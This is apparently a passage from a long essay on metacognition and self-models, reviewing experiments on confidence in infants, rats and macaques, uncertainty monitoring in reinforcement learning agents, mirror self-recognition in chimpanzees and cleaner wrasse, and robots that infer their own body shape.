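If an animal's confidence always rose and fell with its knowledge, an observer could not tell whether the animal was monitoring its knowledge or just using it. An experiment with infants has this problem. Goupil and Kouider had 12- and 18-month-olds point to the box they thought held a toy, then let them search it. The toy was out of reach in a hidden pocket, so the researchers could measure how long each infant persisted. The infants' persistence depended on whether they had chosen correctly as well as on how long they had waited to choose. Proust argues that if they had been acting only on the strength of their memories, only the wait would have mattered. But memories can differ in strength after the same wait, and a strong memory would lead to both a correct choice and a long search.

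Recordings from rats raise a similar difficulty. In experiments by Adam Kepecs and colleagues, rats judged which odour dominated a mixture, then either waited several seconds for a reward or gave up and started again. About 20% of the neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain, predicted whether the rat had chosen correctly. Proust reports that these neurons tracked accuracy rather than predicted reward, and that the rats' confidence could differ between right and wrong choices about the same mixture. The results rule out a single learned value for each mixture, but not values learned for the rat's own noisy impressions, which would also be lower when the rat was likely to be wrong.

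Researchers can separate confidence from knowledge more directly by disrupting the brain. In *Time-sensitive prefrontal involvement in associating confidence with task performance illustrates metacognitive introspection*, Yudian Cai and colleagues describe doing this with two macaques. After judging which picture had the better resolution, a monkey had to keep its hand on the screen for an unpredictable time to qualify for a reward. Normally the monkeys held on longer after right answers. The researchers gave single magnetic pulses to area 46d of the prefrontal cortex, or sham pulses for comparison. When a real pulse came a tenth of a second after the pictures appeared, the monkeys were as accurate and as fast as before and waited as long on average, but they stopped waiting longer after right answers. A pulse a tenth of a second after the decision did not have this effect.

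Subias and colleagues see this result, and others like it, as one way to address Perner's distinction, because the monkeys had the relevant knowledge but behaved as if they did not. Miyamoto and colleagues found a similar separation between memory and confidence in 2017. Such findings are hard to reconcile with the claim that acting confidently is just part of having a memory, since the memory can remain without the appropriate confidence.

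The risk account can explain much of this evidence. Estimating a risk is a further step beyond seeing a picture, so a pulse could disrupt the estimate without affecting sight. However, the monkeys' average waiting time did not change, which suggests that the pulses did not make them bolder or more cautious in general. Instead, the pulses removed the connection between how long the monkeys waited and whether they were right. Area 46d therefore seems to supply information about whether a decision is correct, rather than an attitude towards losing. It remains unclear whether that information is about the monkey ("I may be wrong") or about the picture ("this may not be the sharper one").

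*Submetacognition*, a 2026 conference paper, proposes that animals and people can guide their actions flexibly by keeping track of what they do, and rarely if ever need to represent their own mental states. A monkey could, for instance, wait less after a slow answer. But Cai and colleagues' monkeys seem to have relied on response time only after the pulses that disrupted their confidence, perhaps because they had lost a better signal.

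Confidence can also mislead without any disruption. In a 2017 experiment by Ferrigno and colleagues, macaques' bets varied with the contrast of the pictures, much as people expect to remember words in large type better, though they remember them no better. Ferrigno, Bueno and Cantlon point out in *A similar basis for judging confidence in monkeys and humans* (2019) that people sometimes judge their confidence by rules of thumb, without direct access to their memories.

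The macaques' illusion suggests that their confidence is a representation. Philosophers commonly hold that a state represents something only if it can misrepresent it. A memory can misrepresent a picture, but it can't misrepresent its own strength, because it just has that strength. An overconfident monkey therefore seems to have a second state that misrepresents how strong the memory is.

A sceptic can answer that the second state may correctly register how easily the monkey processed the picture. *Linking Metacognition and Mindreading* explains betting in general this way. Easy processing feels pleasant, and people in a pleasant mood take more risks. On this explanation, a person or a monkey can bet more after an easy trial without representing that it was easy. The illusion would then come from a feeling that usually, but not always, accompanies success.

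### Three criteria for any system

Each of these findings has a first-order explanation, but the explanations differ. It would be hard for any one of them to explain a signal that met three criteria at once. The criteria apply equally to monkeys, people and machines.

The signal should be *separable*, meaning that a researcher can alter it and change the system's confidence without changing how well the system does the task. This excludes cases in which acting confidently is just using what one knows. The pulses to area 46d meet this criterion for one perceptual task in two monkeys. But separability is not enough. If a researcher could scramble the dot-sorting agent's value estimates without affecting how it sorts, those estimates would also be separable, yet they might only predict reward.

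The system should also *use the signal across many tasks*, for example to decline, to bet and to decide whether to look again. A crowded picture, a faint tone and a half-forgotten photograph have little in common except that the animal may be wrong about them and may lose food as a result. A test therefore has to separate the animal's uncertainty from other risks. Suppose an animal has a 50% chance of a reward in two tasks, in the first because it saw the food poorly and in the second because the apparatus gives food at random. A second look helps only in the first task, but an animal guided by risk alone would treat the two alike. Miyamoto and colleagues' choice between skill and luck is a step towards such a test.

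This criterion should require a signal to serve several purposes within one domain, such as memory or perception, rather than across all domains. Cai and colleagues report that macaques' ability to judge their confidence is highly specific to memory or perception, and they cite growing evidence that people's ability is specialised too.

Finally, the signal should *misrepresent systematically*, with errors that make sense as errors about the system itself. The contrast illusion is ambiguous on this point, but an experimenter could test for such errors by fitting an animal with lenses that slightly blur its sight. The animal would probably be overconfident at first. If it failed on a few kinds of picture and then became more cautious about every task that required sharp sight, including ones it had not yet failed, its mistake would seem to have been about its own eyesight. If it had to learn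 separately which pictures now led to failure, it would only have been wrong about the pictures. Because blurred pictures also look different, a better experiment would impair the animal's processing without changing what it sees.

A system that met all three criteria would have a signal about its own states, which Carruthers and Williams require for metacognition. It might still lack a concept of knowledge, in which case Perner could deny that it knew it was uncertain.

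## Uncertainty monitoring in reinforcement learning agents

RL agents can take an opt-out test like the one given to macaques. In *Using Tools From Animal Psychology to Measure Metacognition in Artificial Intelligence*, Voudouris, Voudouris and Cheke (2025) gave such a test to deep RL agents and vision-language models. The systems learned to tell apart two stimuli that were sometimes very similar. Right answers earned a reward and wrong ones a punishment, but the systems could also decline to answer. The researchers measured how often the systems declined and how this varied with the similarity of the stimuli. They report "some limited evidence" that the systems monitor their own uncertainty when making risky decisions.

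This is probably the most direct test so far, but it is hard to evaluate because the published account is a one-page conference abstract. The abstract doesn't describe the agents or give any scores, and it states a single conclusion for the RL agents and the vision-language models together, although only the RL agents could count as nonlinguistic. The measure corresponds to the weaker of the two criteria for animals, which an agent that only averages its rewards would also meet. The abstract mentions no forced trials, so a reader can't tell whether the agents were more accurate when they chose to answer than when they had to.

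A weak result could also understate what such agents can do. With the payoffs from the earlier dot-sorting example, an agent that is still guessing loses an average of 1 point per answer. It may learn to decline every trial before it learns to tell the stimuli apart, and it will then decline easy and hard trials at nearly the same rate. Animal experimenters usually avoid this problem by teaching the discrimination before adding the option to decline.

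Language models have done somewhat better on tests of this kind. *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* reports increasingly strong evidence of certain metacognitive abilities in leading models released since early 2024. Its methods also draw on animal research and don't rely on what the models say about themselves. But those models learned from human writing, so their success provides little evidence about agents without language. The parts of such an agent that might carry information about the agent itself provide more informative evidence.

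### The value function as a prediction about the agent

A value function predicts reward under the agent's own policy, so the correct estimate depends on how well the agent acts. Suppose an agent's policy is to jump over a gap, and it earns 10 points if it lands on the other side and nothing if it falls. The value of standing in front of the gap is 9 for an agent that lands 90% of the time and 4 for one that lands 40% of the time. If the second agent improves with practice until it also lands 90% of the time, an estimate of 4 becomes too low, although nothing outside the agent has changed.

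That is a reason to think the estimate is about the agent, but not a conclusive one. A signpost giving a 40-minute walk to the next village is right only for people who walk at a certain speed, but it still describes the path, and nobody could use it to find out how fast they walk.

An ordinary value function resembles the signpost because it takes the agent's situation as input but not the agent's skill. If an engineer weakened the agent's legs so that it landed only 40% of the time, the value estimate would stay at 9 until the agent had fallen often enough to correct it. The correction might spread to gaps that look similar, but the network has no single quantity for jumping ability that would lower its estimates for every jumping task. The estimate also combines skill with luck. A value of 5 could mean that the agent makes the jump half the time, or that it always makes the jump but finds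 the reward missing half the time. A value function alone cannot separate these two possibilities, as Miyamoto and colleagues' macaques had to do.

One experiment suggests that reward training does not readily fill this gap. In *Understanding human metacontrol and its pathologies using deep neural networks*, Sandbrink, Hunt and Summerfield gave people and deep RL agents a task in which their control over the results of their actions changed from time to time. The RL agents could adapt to these changes and solve the task only when the researchers designed them to predict "action prediction errors", roughly the mismatches between the action an agent selects and what follows. The agents gained this ability through training, but the researchers had decided that the agents should track errors in their own actions.

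It also matters what the value estimate does. In an actor-critic agent, one component (the actor) chooses actions and another (the critic) estimates values. After each action, the critic supplies an error signal:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Here V is the critic's estimate and s′ is the new situation. The actor learns from δ, but an engineer can delete the critic after training and the agent will play exactly as before, so the critic regulates learning but not decisions. One could call this monitoring and control in Nelson and Narens's sense, with learning as the object-level process. Shea and colleagues would not count it, because they exclude control that uses only values.

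Proust warns against settling such cases by stipulation. She argues that defining metacognition as a second-order state makes theory a matter of definition and hinders new research. The warning is fair, but a definition that included every critic would be just as unhelpful, since it would make nearly all actor-critic agents metacognitive before anyone had tested them. It is more useful to test whether an agent's estimates respond to changes in its ability. An ordinary critic's estimates do so only after the agent has learned the consequences of those changes case by case.

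### What a trained memory keeps track of

A recurrent agent also carries information from one moment to the next, and some tasks reward it for keeping track of how much it has found out. The simplest is the two-armed bandit, in which the agent chooses repeatedly between two options, called arms. Each arm gives a reward with a fixed probability that the agent doesn't know.

An ideal learner needs to remember only how many times each arm has given a reward (s) and how many times it has not (f). If every reward probability was equally likely at the start, the learner's best estimate of an arm's reward probability is m = (s + 1)/(s + f + 2), and the standard deviation of its belief is the square root of m(1 − m)/(s + f + 3). The table shows three arms with the same estimate.

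| Record of the arm | Estimated chance of paying | Standard deviation | Estimate after one more success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 success, 1 failure | 0.50 | 0.22 | 0.60 |
| 5 successes, 5 failures | 0.50 | 0.14 | 0.54 |
| 50 successes, 50 failures | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.505 |

The difference in certainty affects what the learner should do. Suppose it has two pulls left and must choose between an arm with 1 success and 1 failure and an arm with 50 of each. If it starts with the little-known arm, half the time it succeeds, raises its estimate to 0.60 and pulls the same arm again. The other half, it fails and switches to the well-known arm, which succeeds with probability 0.50. Its expected total is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.60 + 0.5 × 0.50 = 1.05. If it starts with the well-known arm, the total is only about 1.002, because one more pull barely changes its estimate. An agent that kept only the two estimates would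 see no difference between the arms and would sometimes choose the worse one.

*Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues, 2020) examined whether ordinary training produces a learner of this kind. The study used *meta-training*, in which an agent practises on many versions of a task. Each episode lasted 20 steps and had new payout probabilities, which the agent had to discover using only its recurrent memory. There were four bandit tasks and ten tasks of predicting the next observation. The researchers could calculate what an ideal learner would do in every task, and the trained agents behaved almost exactly like it. In the bandit tasks, they also earned almost the same rewards as the ideal learner.

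The researchers then compared the agents' internal states with the ideal learner's. They trained a separate network to translate an agent's memory into the records an ideal learner would hold, and found that acting on the translation brought the same reward. Translating the ideal learner's records into agent memory worked less well and sometimes led to worse choices. Mikulik and colleagues suspect that the agents remember more than they need. An ideal learner holds the same record after success-failure-success as after failure-success-success, but the agent's memory may differ between the two, so one record may correspond to several memory states.

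A powerful enough translator can recover an ideal learner's counts from an agent's memory even if the agent doesn't track them. In the bandit tasks, the memories of untrained networks often matched the ideal learner's records about as closely as those of trained ones. This is possible because a large network with random connections keeps a nearly unique trace of everything that has happened to it, and the translator can work out the counts from that trace. Better evidence of tracking is that the trained agents also chose as an ideal learner would, which they could hardly have done without using information about how often they had tried each arm.

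Later work found this ability less robust than the bandit results suggest. In *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation*, Kuo, Dabney and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison on six kinds of task with two kinds of agent. One was an ordinary recurrent agent that learned from reward alone. The other had an extra component that learned to predict the next observation and reward, and summarised the past as a probability distribution. Both came close to the best possible reward on bandits, but the second agent's summary matched the ideal learner's belief more closely.

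The difference affected behaviour in tasks where the agent had to give up points for information. In the Tiger task, one door hides a treasure and the other a tiger. Opening the treasure door gains 10 points, and opening the tiger door loses 100. The agent can give up 1 point to listen for the tiger, though it sometimes hears it behind the wrong door. Opening a door gains points on average only when the agent is at least 91% sure where the treasure is. If the sounds are right 80% of the time, the agent is 80% sure after one sound and 94% sure after two that agree. Both agents learned the easier versions of the task. In the hardest version, where the tiger moved and the sounds were least reliable, only the agent with the predictive component came close to the best possible reward.

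Another task had ten ordinary arms, one of which gave 5 points while the rest gave 1. An eleventh arm gave a small reward whose size revealed which arm was the good one. The ordinary agent learned to pull the informative arm first but did not consistently use the information, whereas the predictive agent learned to do both. The ordinary agent's mistake resembles that of Jordan and colleagues' capuchins, whose informative looks did not significantly improve their choices. Information-seeking tests therefore need careful interpretation, since an agent can learn to seek information without being able to use it.

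de Vries, He and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Laplace Variational Recurrent Networks*, used another way of reading uncertainty from ordinary recurrent agents. They calculated a probability distribution around each memory state from how strongly the network's output responded to small changes in that state. The distributions were too narrow, as if the agents were overconfident, and they did not settle down as evidence accumulated. The researchers acknowledge that their method imposes a Bayesian description on agents that do not use one. The overconfidence is therefore a property of the distributions they constructed, and need not show up in the agents' choices. Their result is compatible with Mikulik and colleagues' finding, because an agent can act well on what its memory contains even if no simple reading of that memory gives a well-calibrated level of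 confidence.

### Whether this uncertainty is about the agent

A learner's uncertainty about an arm concerns its own state of knowledge in one clear sense. Suppose one arm always gives a reward of 1, the other always gives 0, and the learner has two pulls. If it doesn't know which arm is which, it can expect 0.5 from the first pull and 1 from the second, for a total of 1.5. If it does know, it can expect 2. The arms are the same in both cases, so the difference of 0.5 comes from what the learner knows. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, notes more generally that an ideal learner usually gets less reward early on than an agent that already knows the best policy, because it has to explore first. The value function of such a learner depends on what it has found out, as well as on its skill and the world.

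However, the ideal learner uses only public information, so an observer who counted the successes and failures could arrive at the same uncertainty. The agent would have a private cue only if its memory could differ from the true record, for example because noise had corrupted its memory of one arm. An agent that monitored its own knowledge should then try that arm again, whereas one that merely used its memory would treat the corrupted memory as accurate and could be confidently wrong. Neither Mikulik and colleagues nor Kuo and colleagues tested this, and their training gave the agents no reason to develop such a check, since the agents' memories never became unreliable in this way.

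An ideal learner also ignores its uncertainty once it can no longer use what it learns. On the last pull, it values an arm with 1 win and 1 loss the same as an arm with 50 wins and 50 losses, although many people would prefer the one they know better. *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (2022) calls such agents ambiguity-neutral, because they act in new situations as if the uncertainty were known. It also modifies meta-training to produce agents that are sensitive to ambiguity and act differently where they lack knowledge. This is encouraging because it shows that experience can teach an agent to treat unknown odds differently from known ones. But the agent may only be responding to how little evidence it has about an option, which reflects its history with that option rather than its reliability as a learner.

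### Monitors that designers build in

Some researchers give the agent a component for self-monitoring instead of waiting for it to emerge. In an influential design, Pasquali, Timmermans and Cleeremans (2010) paired a network that performs a task with a smaller, second-order network that bets on the first network's performance. Vargas Mazuera's Montreal master's thesis, *Metacognitive Architecture for Perceptual and Social Systems* (2025), adapts this design to RL. The first network reconstructs its input as well as doing its task. The second receives the difference between the input and the reconstruction, and has two output units, one for a high bet and one for a low bet.

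In simple pattern-recognition tasks, the second network learned to bet much better than an untrained one. Adding it improved the first network's accuracy significantly in only one of three conditions, from 54% to 57%. In the RL experiments, agents played five simplified Atari games. Vargas Mazuera tested agents with the second network, with a "cascade" that lets activity in the first network build up gradually over 50 steps, and with both. The table gives each version's average reward after training, over three runs.

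| Game | Basic agent | Second network | Cascade | Both | Actor-critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seaquest | 1.2 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 3.1 | 0.6 |
| Asterix | 2.5 | 5.5 | 1.6 | 4.5 | 2.1 |
| Breakout | 6.1 | 6.2 | 6.8 | 8.1 | 11.7 |
| Space Invaders | 19.7 | 21.0 | 29.6 | 26.8 | 59.3 |
| Freeway | 29.0 | 25.0 | 32.6 | 34.2 | 0.2 |

The second network alone made a significant difference only in Asterix. The second network and the cascade together beat the basic agent significantly in three games, but training took about ten times as long, mostly because of the cascade. Vargas Mazuera likens the actor-critic's critic to self-evaluation and ranks the combined system above the actor-critic in every game, using a statistic that penalises variation between runs. The actor-critic's average reward was far higher than the combined system's in Breakout and Space Invaders, and much lower in Freeway. Each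 version was run only three times, so none of these comparisons is very reliable.

The scores matter less here than what the second network learned to bet on. In the games, the correct bet was "high" whenever the latest reward exceeded a running average of recent rewards. The network was therefore learning to recognise good moments in the game rather than good decisions, and an agent that had played badly but been lucky should still have bet high. The bets influenced the agent's actions only by changing the first network during training. The signal the second network produces is close to an ordinary prediction of reward, although the design looks second-order because that network takes its input partly from the first.

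Xie (2026), in *Self-Monitoring Benefits from Structural Integration*, tested whether an agent uses a monitor that its designer has added. The agent moved around a ring-shaped world, collecting food and avoiding predators. One module output confidence and surprise, another predicted the agent's future internal states, and a third adjusted how heavily the agent discounted later rewards. These modules brought no significant benefit over 20 training runs.

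The reason was that the outputs hardly varied. In one run that Xie examined closely, confidence stayed near 0.47 for 10,000 steps, with a standard deviation of 0.002, and did not change even when a predator caught the agent. Artificially changing the value by 0.5 barely affected the agent's choice of action. Xie explains that the outputs only repackaged information the agent already had, so the agent learned to ignore them. Another likely reason is that nothing in the training required confidence to match the agent's accuracy. The module had a training target for surprise but none for confidence, so the label "confidence" described what the designer hoped the output would measure, not what it measured.

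Xie then rewired the agent so that it could not ignore the modules. Low confidence now increased exploration, surprise triggered communication between parts of the network, and the predicted internal states went straight into the policy. In a more difficult world where predators changed their behaviour and some food was poisonous, the versions obtained the following amounts of food per death:

| Version of the agent | Food per death |
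|---|---|
| Monitors added on | 0.90 |
| Monitors wired into decisions | 1.08 |
| No monitors | 1.03 |
| No monitors, larger network | 1.18 |

Building the monitors into the agent's decision-making probably helped compared with adding them on (p = 0.06), but the resulting agent did no better than one without monitors, and a slightly larger network without them scored highest. The differences among these three agents could easily be chance. Xie concludes that a monitor's output should feed into the agent's decisions, which seems right, but the experiment doesn't show that monitoring is useful in this environment, where an agent may not need it.

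Kawato and Cortese (2021), in *From internal models toward metacognitive AI*, proposed an architecture in which a monitor influences perception, action and learning. The architecture has many pairs of models. In each pair, one model predicts sensory input from a description of the world, and the other infers a description from the input. A supervising network compares the two and also uses errors in predicting reward. Pairs with small errors receive a high "responsibility signal", which determines which pairs guide perception and action and which learn. This would be a clear case of control based on the reliability of the agent's own processes, but it is a theory of how brains might work and a plan for AI, and Kawato and Cortese did not train an agent to test it.

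*When to ASK* (Monteiro, Gavenski and colleagues, 2026) shows a simpler monitor of this kind working in practice. The monitor runs a trained RL policy several times on the same situation, randomly switching off different units each time. If the results vary widely, the system treats the policy as uncertain and asks a language model to suggest an action. The full system therefore uses language, but the monitor does not, and it could trigger a longer search instead. The variation across runs serves the same purpose as disagreement within an ensemble. It counts as metacognitive under Shea and colleagues' definition because a separate rule uses it to decide when to seek help, although the engineers wrote that rule and the policy did not learn it.

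Some agents monitor their learning instead of their decisions. *Meta-Cognitive Reinforcement Learning with Self-Doubt and Recovery* (Zhang, Su and Li, 2026) describes an agent with a "meta-trust" variable between 0 and 1. Trust falls quickly when the agent's errors in predicting value become erratic and recovers slowly when they become steadier. Low trust reduces the learning rate, so the agent changes its policy less while its learning seems unreliable. The paper uses "self-doubt" to mean this reliability signal, not a psychological state.

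To test the idea, they took 23 saved versions of an agent and temporarily disrupted their training by randomly reversing the signal that indicates whether an action was better or worse than expected. They then compared recovery with and without the monitor. The version with the monitor ended with the higher reward in 13 of the 23 cases and recovered more efficiently in 12. A fair coin would land heads at least 13 times in 23 flips about a third of the time, so this is no real evidence of a benefit, although the abstract claims higher returns and significantly fewer late failures. The monitor did better after moderate collapses, with more efficient recovery in six of eight cases, but that is a small sample.

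The signal in these experiments was also simpler than the one the theory describes. When the agent's total reward dropped sharply, the monitor cut the learning rate by 15%. An outside observer who could see the scores could have done the same. Still, the system used monitoring to control learning, as Nelson and Narens's student does when deciding how long to study, although it followed a fixed rule that the agent had no part in developing.

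### How far these agents get

The table shows where each kind of agent falls on the earlier ladder of cases, from behaviour that varies with difficulty to the judgement "I do not know". It also separates what the designers built in from what came from training.

| Agent or component | What designers supplied | What training produced | Highest step with evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opt-out agents of Voudouris and colleagues | The option to decline | Some tendency to decline hard trials | Behaviour varies with difficulty |
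| Ordinary value function | A component for predicting reward | The predictions | A quantity tracks success |
| Recurrent agents of Mikulik and colleagues | A memory and many versions of a task | Choices that depend on the amount of evidence | Uncertainty guides the search for information |
| Second network of Vargas Mazuera | The network and the rule for a correct bet | Bets on above-average reward | A quantity tracks success |
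| Add-on monitors of Xie | The modules and their names | A nearly constant confidence output | None for confidence |
| Policy monitor of Monteiro and colleagues | The measure of uncertainty and the rule for seeking help | The policy that the rule monitors | A quantity controls further processing |
| Learning monitor of Zhang and colleagues | The signal and the rule for using it | The policy whose learning the rule adjusts | A quantity controls learning |

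The recurrent agents are the most interesting case because nobody designed them to track their uncertainty. They reach the same step as the engineered monitors only if pulling an arm to learn about it counts as controlling one's own cognition. Proust's emphasis on informational goals suggests that it does, although her requirement of conscious feelings would exclude the agents or at least leave the matter open. Carruthers and Williams could treat the pull as they treat an ape looking into a tube, as a question about the arm rather than about what the agent knows.

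None of these experiments shows an agent representing uncertainty as its own, by treating its reliability as something that can change while the task stays the same. Sandbrink and colleagues' agents come closest, since they distinguish a loss of control over their actions from a change in rewards, but the researchers chose that quantity for them and tested it in one kind of task. The separability criterion has produced only a negative result here, when Xie altered a confidence signal and found that the agent did not use it. None of the studies tested whether altering an uncertainty signal that an agent does use would change its caution without changing its skill.

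These agents are further from judging "I do not know", because that judgement requires a concept of knowledge that also applies to others. Vargas Mazuera also tried the second network in games with several agents, but each agent bet only on its own reward. No agent in these studies had to work out what another agent knew, or whether another agent was more likely than itself to be right.

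## Self-models of body, place and plans

An agent could represent things about itself besides its uncertainty, such as the shape of its body, its location, the events it causes, or its next action. Researchers can check for these more easily, because they can measure a robot's leg or record an agent's next move and compare the result with the agent's internal state.

An internal state is a self-model if it changes when some feature of the agent changes and the agent uses it to guide its behaviour. Even a simple state can qualify. For example, a cleaning robot might store a reading of its battery's charge and return to its dock when the reading falls below 20%. A log of the motor's temperature that only the manufacturer looks at is not a self-model, because the robot doesn't use it to guide its behaviour.

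In *Animal Self-Awareness*, DeGrazia distinguishes four kinds of self-awareness. Narrative identity is a sense of one's life as a story, introspective awareness is awareness of one's own mental states, and social self-awareness is awareness of one's position among others. The fourth kind, bodily agential self-awareness, is awareness of one's body as one's own and under one's control. Most self-models that researchers have looked for in machines correspond to parts of this fourth kind.

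| Self-model of | What the state tracks | Closest match in DeGrazia's scheme |
|---|---|---|
| The body | Its shape and the position of its parts | Bodily agential: sensing one's limbs |
| Location | Where the agent is and has been | Bodily agential: awareness of place and time |
| Effects | Which changes the agent caused | Bodily agential: awareness that one can act |
| Coming actions | What the agent will do next | Introspective, if the agent recognises them as its intentions |

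The match is loose because DeGrazia is describing kinds of awareness, and a self-model can exist without any awareness. An agent can also have several self-models without having a single model of itself. DeGrazia cites an experiment in which brain surgery made a frog confuse left and right when snapping at prey, though it still walked around barriers correctly. The frog seems to locate prey with one system and steer with another. DeGrazia takes this as some evidence that frogs lack an integrated sense of themselves in the world.

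### The mirror test

The best-known test for a self-model in animals uses a mirror. Gordon Gallup introduced it in 1970 and described it again in *Self-Recognition in Primates* (1977). He kept each young chimpanzee alone in a small cage facing a full-length mirror for ten days. At first the chimpanzees threatened the reflection and called to it, as if it were another chimpanzee. After two or three days they began using the mirror to groom parts of their bodies they couldn't otherwise see and to pick food from their teeth.

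Gallup then anaesthetised each chimpanzee, took the mirror away, and painted red dye on one eyebrow ridge and the top of the opposite ear. He had tried the dye on his own skin to make sure he couldn't smell or feel it. After the chimpanzees recovered, he counted how often they touched the marks, first without the mirror and then with it. They touched them more than 25 times as often with the mirror. Some also examined and smelled the fingers they had used. Other chimpanzees, which had never seen a mirror, ignored their marks and treated the reflection as a stranger.

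Monkeys failed the mirror test of self-recognition. Gallup gave one macaque more than 2,400 hours with a mirror over five months, and it showed no convincing sign of recognising itself. Monkeys can still learn to turn away from a reflection of food to reach the food itself, so they do understand something about mirrors.

Heyes (1995), in *Self-recognition in primates*, objects to the order of the two counts. The count without the mirror always came first, when the animals had had less time to recover from the anaesthetic. Chimpanzees often touch their faces, and they might have done so more in the second period just because they were more awake. Gallup's chimpanzees without mirror experience had also been under anaesthetic, but Heyes considers them an inadequate control. She adds that later results were much less dramatic. In one study, 30 chimpanzees touched their marks an average of 2.5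 times without a mirror and 3.9 times with one. In another, only one of 11 chimpanzees touched its marks more with the mirror.

Heyes proposed comparing touches to the marked ear and eyebrow with touches to the unmarked ones, with and without a mirror. A sleepy animal would touch both sides less. Only an animal that used the mirror to find the marks should prefer the marked side with the mirror and show no preference without it.

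### Fish that scrape their throats

The most disputed results come from the cleaner wrasse, a small reef fish that eats parasites off other fish. In an early study, *If a fish can pass the mark test*, three of four wrasse passed. *Further evidence for the capacity of mirror self-recognition in cleaner fish* (Kohda, Sogawa and colleagues, 2022) repeated the test with 14 new fish. The researchers injected a brown mark resembling a parasite just under the skin of the throat, where a fish could see it only in a mirror. All 14 scraped their throats on the bottom of the tank when they had a mirror, and none did without one. Blue and green marks had no such effect. The table shows the main controls.

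| Mark and setting | Fish | Throat scrapes per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Brown mark, mirror covered | 8 | 0 |
| Brown mark, mirror visible | 8 | 2.31 |
| Brown mark, fish new to mirrors | 9 | 0.44 |
| Deeper injection, no mirror | 6 | 2.50 |
| Deeper injection, mirror visible | 6 | 2.75 |
| Brown mark, facing another marked fish through glass | 6 | 0 |

Critics had suggested that the fish could feel the mark. The deeper injections count against this, because fish that could feel the mark scraped with or without a mirror. In Hakai Magazine's *Is This Fish Self-Aware?*, Gallup suggested instead that the wrasse took the reflection for another fish and were motioning to it to remove its parasite. But then they should also have scraped when they saw a marked fish through the glass. An automatic reaction to parasites is also unlikely. *If a fish can pass the mark test* points out that wrasse normally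 bite parasites they see, so an automatic reaction would have made them bite the mirror.

These controls are better than those in many ape studies, but they have not ended the dispute. Gallup and Anderson (2020), in *Self-Recognition in Animals*, accept only humans and some great apes as convincing cases. *Fish, mirrors, and a gradualist perspective on self-awareness* notes that it is hard to tell whether a fish near a mirror is looking at itself, and that its scraping counts as self-inspection only on a generous interpretation.

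In *Rapid self-recognition ability in the cleaner fish*, Sogawa, Kobayashi and colleagues (2025) marked nine wrasse that had never seen a mirror. Seven of them attacked the reflection at first. All nine then made unusual movements while watching it, perhaps to check whether it moved as they did. Six scraped their throats within two hours, the quickest after about half an hour, and each did so only after these movements had stopped. Sogawa and colleagues conclude that the fish must have had a sense of self before they saw a mirror, since learning would have taken longer.

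That conclusion is too strong, because fast success can't settle the matter by itself. A wrasse that swims in front of a mirror for half an hour constantly sees the image move when it does, so it may have time to learn the connection. Kohda and colleagues had also interpreted a similar result differently in their 2022 study. Five of the nine fish new to mirrors scraped their throats, and the group expected sceptics to count this against self-recognition, because an animal that has not yet learned what a mirror does should not pass.

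Research with photographs is more informative because a photograph doesn't move with the fish. Sogawa and colleagues report that wrasse recognise themselves in photographs, but only after they have learned to recognise themselves in a mirror. *Cleaner fish recognize self in a mirror via self-face recognition like humans*, in which ten out of ten fish passed the mark test, argues that they do this by recognising their own faces. *Cleaner fish with mirror self-recognition capacity precisely realize their body size* describes an experiment in which 15 wrasse saw photographs of strangers that were their own size, 10% larger or 10% smaller. It concludes that fish with mirror experience have a mental image of their own size. If so, they have a model of their body that they can use when the mirror is out of sight.

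### Matching a body and thinking "that's me"

An animal could pass the mark test by matching what it sees to what it feels. When a wrasse swims upwards in front of a mirror, it senses its own movement and sees its reflection rise. After many such matches, it might connect places on the reflection with places on its own body. A dark spot on the reflection's throat would then lead it to scrape its own throat. It would need a model of its body to do this, but no idea of itself as something with beliefs or a past. Heyes similarly argues that even clear evidence that apes inspect their bodies in mirrors would not imply that they have a concept of self.

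Monkeys also sense and control their bodies, yet they fail the mark test after months of practice. In *Mirror self-recognition and self-identification*, Boyle (2018) argues that an animal can recognise its reflection without being aware of its own mind, but that awareness of its body is not enough. It also needs what Boyle calls objective self-awareness, the capacity for thoughts such as "that's me", which identify something in the world as oneself. Lacking this capacity would explain the monkeys' failure, but so would not learning the connection between image and body, and the mark test can't show which explanation is right.

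Animals can also reach the right behaviour through training. According to Nautilus' *When Does a Consciousness Test Not Test for Consciousness*, B. F. Skinner and his colleagues trained pigeons to use a mirror to find blue dots on a wall and peck at them. The birds then also pecked at dots on their own chests, which a bib hid from direct view. Epstein (1986), in *Self Concept and Other Daemons*, argues that the individual's own body or behaviour partly controls every behaviour that people take as evidence of a self-concept. Such control is close to the two conditions for a self-model and requires much less than a concept of self.

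An engineer could go further and program a robot to pass. Its camera would search for a red spot on anything that looks like a robot, and its arm would then touch the same place on its own head. But the robot would touch its head just as readily on seeing a marked robot across the room. Its internal state varies with marks in view rather than marks on itself, so it fails the first condition and would also fail the control with the fish behind glass.

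A better program would first check whether the image moves when the robot's own motors do. The robot's state would then track marks on its own head, which would give it a narrow self-model, even if one built in by a programmer. But passing the mirror test would not show that the robot had any wider ability. The chimpanzees' success was stronger evidence of wider ability because nobody had taught them to touch marks, and they had already found other uses for the mirror, such as picking their teeth.

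### Robots that work out their own shape

Some robots learn a model of their body that serves many purposes. Bongard, Zykov and Lipson (2006), in *Resilient Machines*, built a four-legged robot with eight motorised joints. Its software knew that the robot consisted of jointed parts but not how they were connected. It worked out the arrangement as follows:

1. The robot made a random movement and recorded how its body tilted.
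2. The software produced 15 candidate models of the body that could account for the tilt.
3. It searched for the movement about which these models disagreed most in their predictions.
4. The robot made that movement, and the software used the result to improve the models.
5. After 16 movements, the software took the most accurate model and used it to find a way of walking forwards in simulation. The robot then walked that way in reality.

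The third step resembles using disagreement within an ensemble to measure ignorance, but here the ignorance is about the robot's own body. To test whether choosing movements this way helped, the researchers compared the method with two versions that made random movements. One collected all its data before building any models, and the other alternated between moving and modelling. They ran each version 30 times on the undamaged robot and 30 times after part of one leg had come off.

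| Method | Runs that found the correct body plan | Average error in the damaged leg's length |
|---|---|---|
| Random movements, models built at the end | 7 of 30 | 5.60 cm |
| Random movements, models built along the way | 8 of 30 | 4.55 cm |
| Movements chosen by disagreement | 13 of 30 | 2.17 cm |

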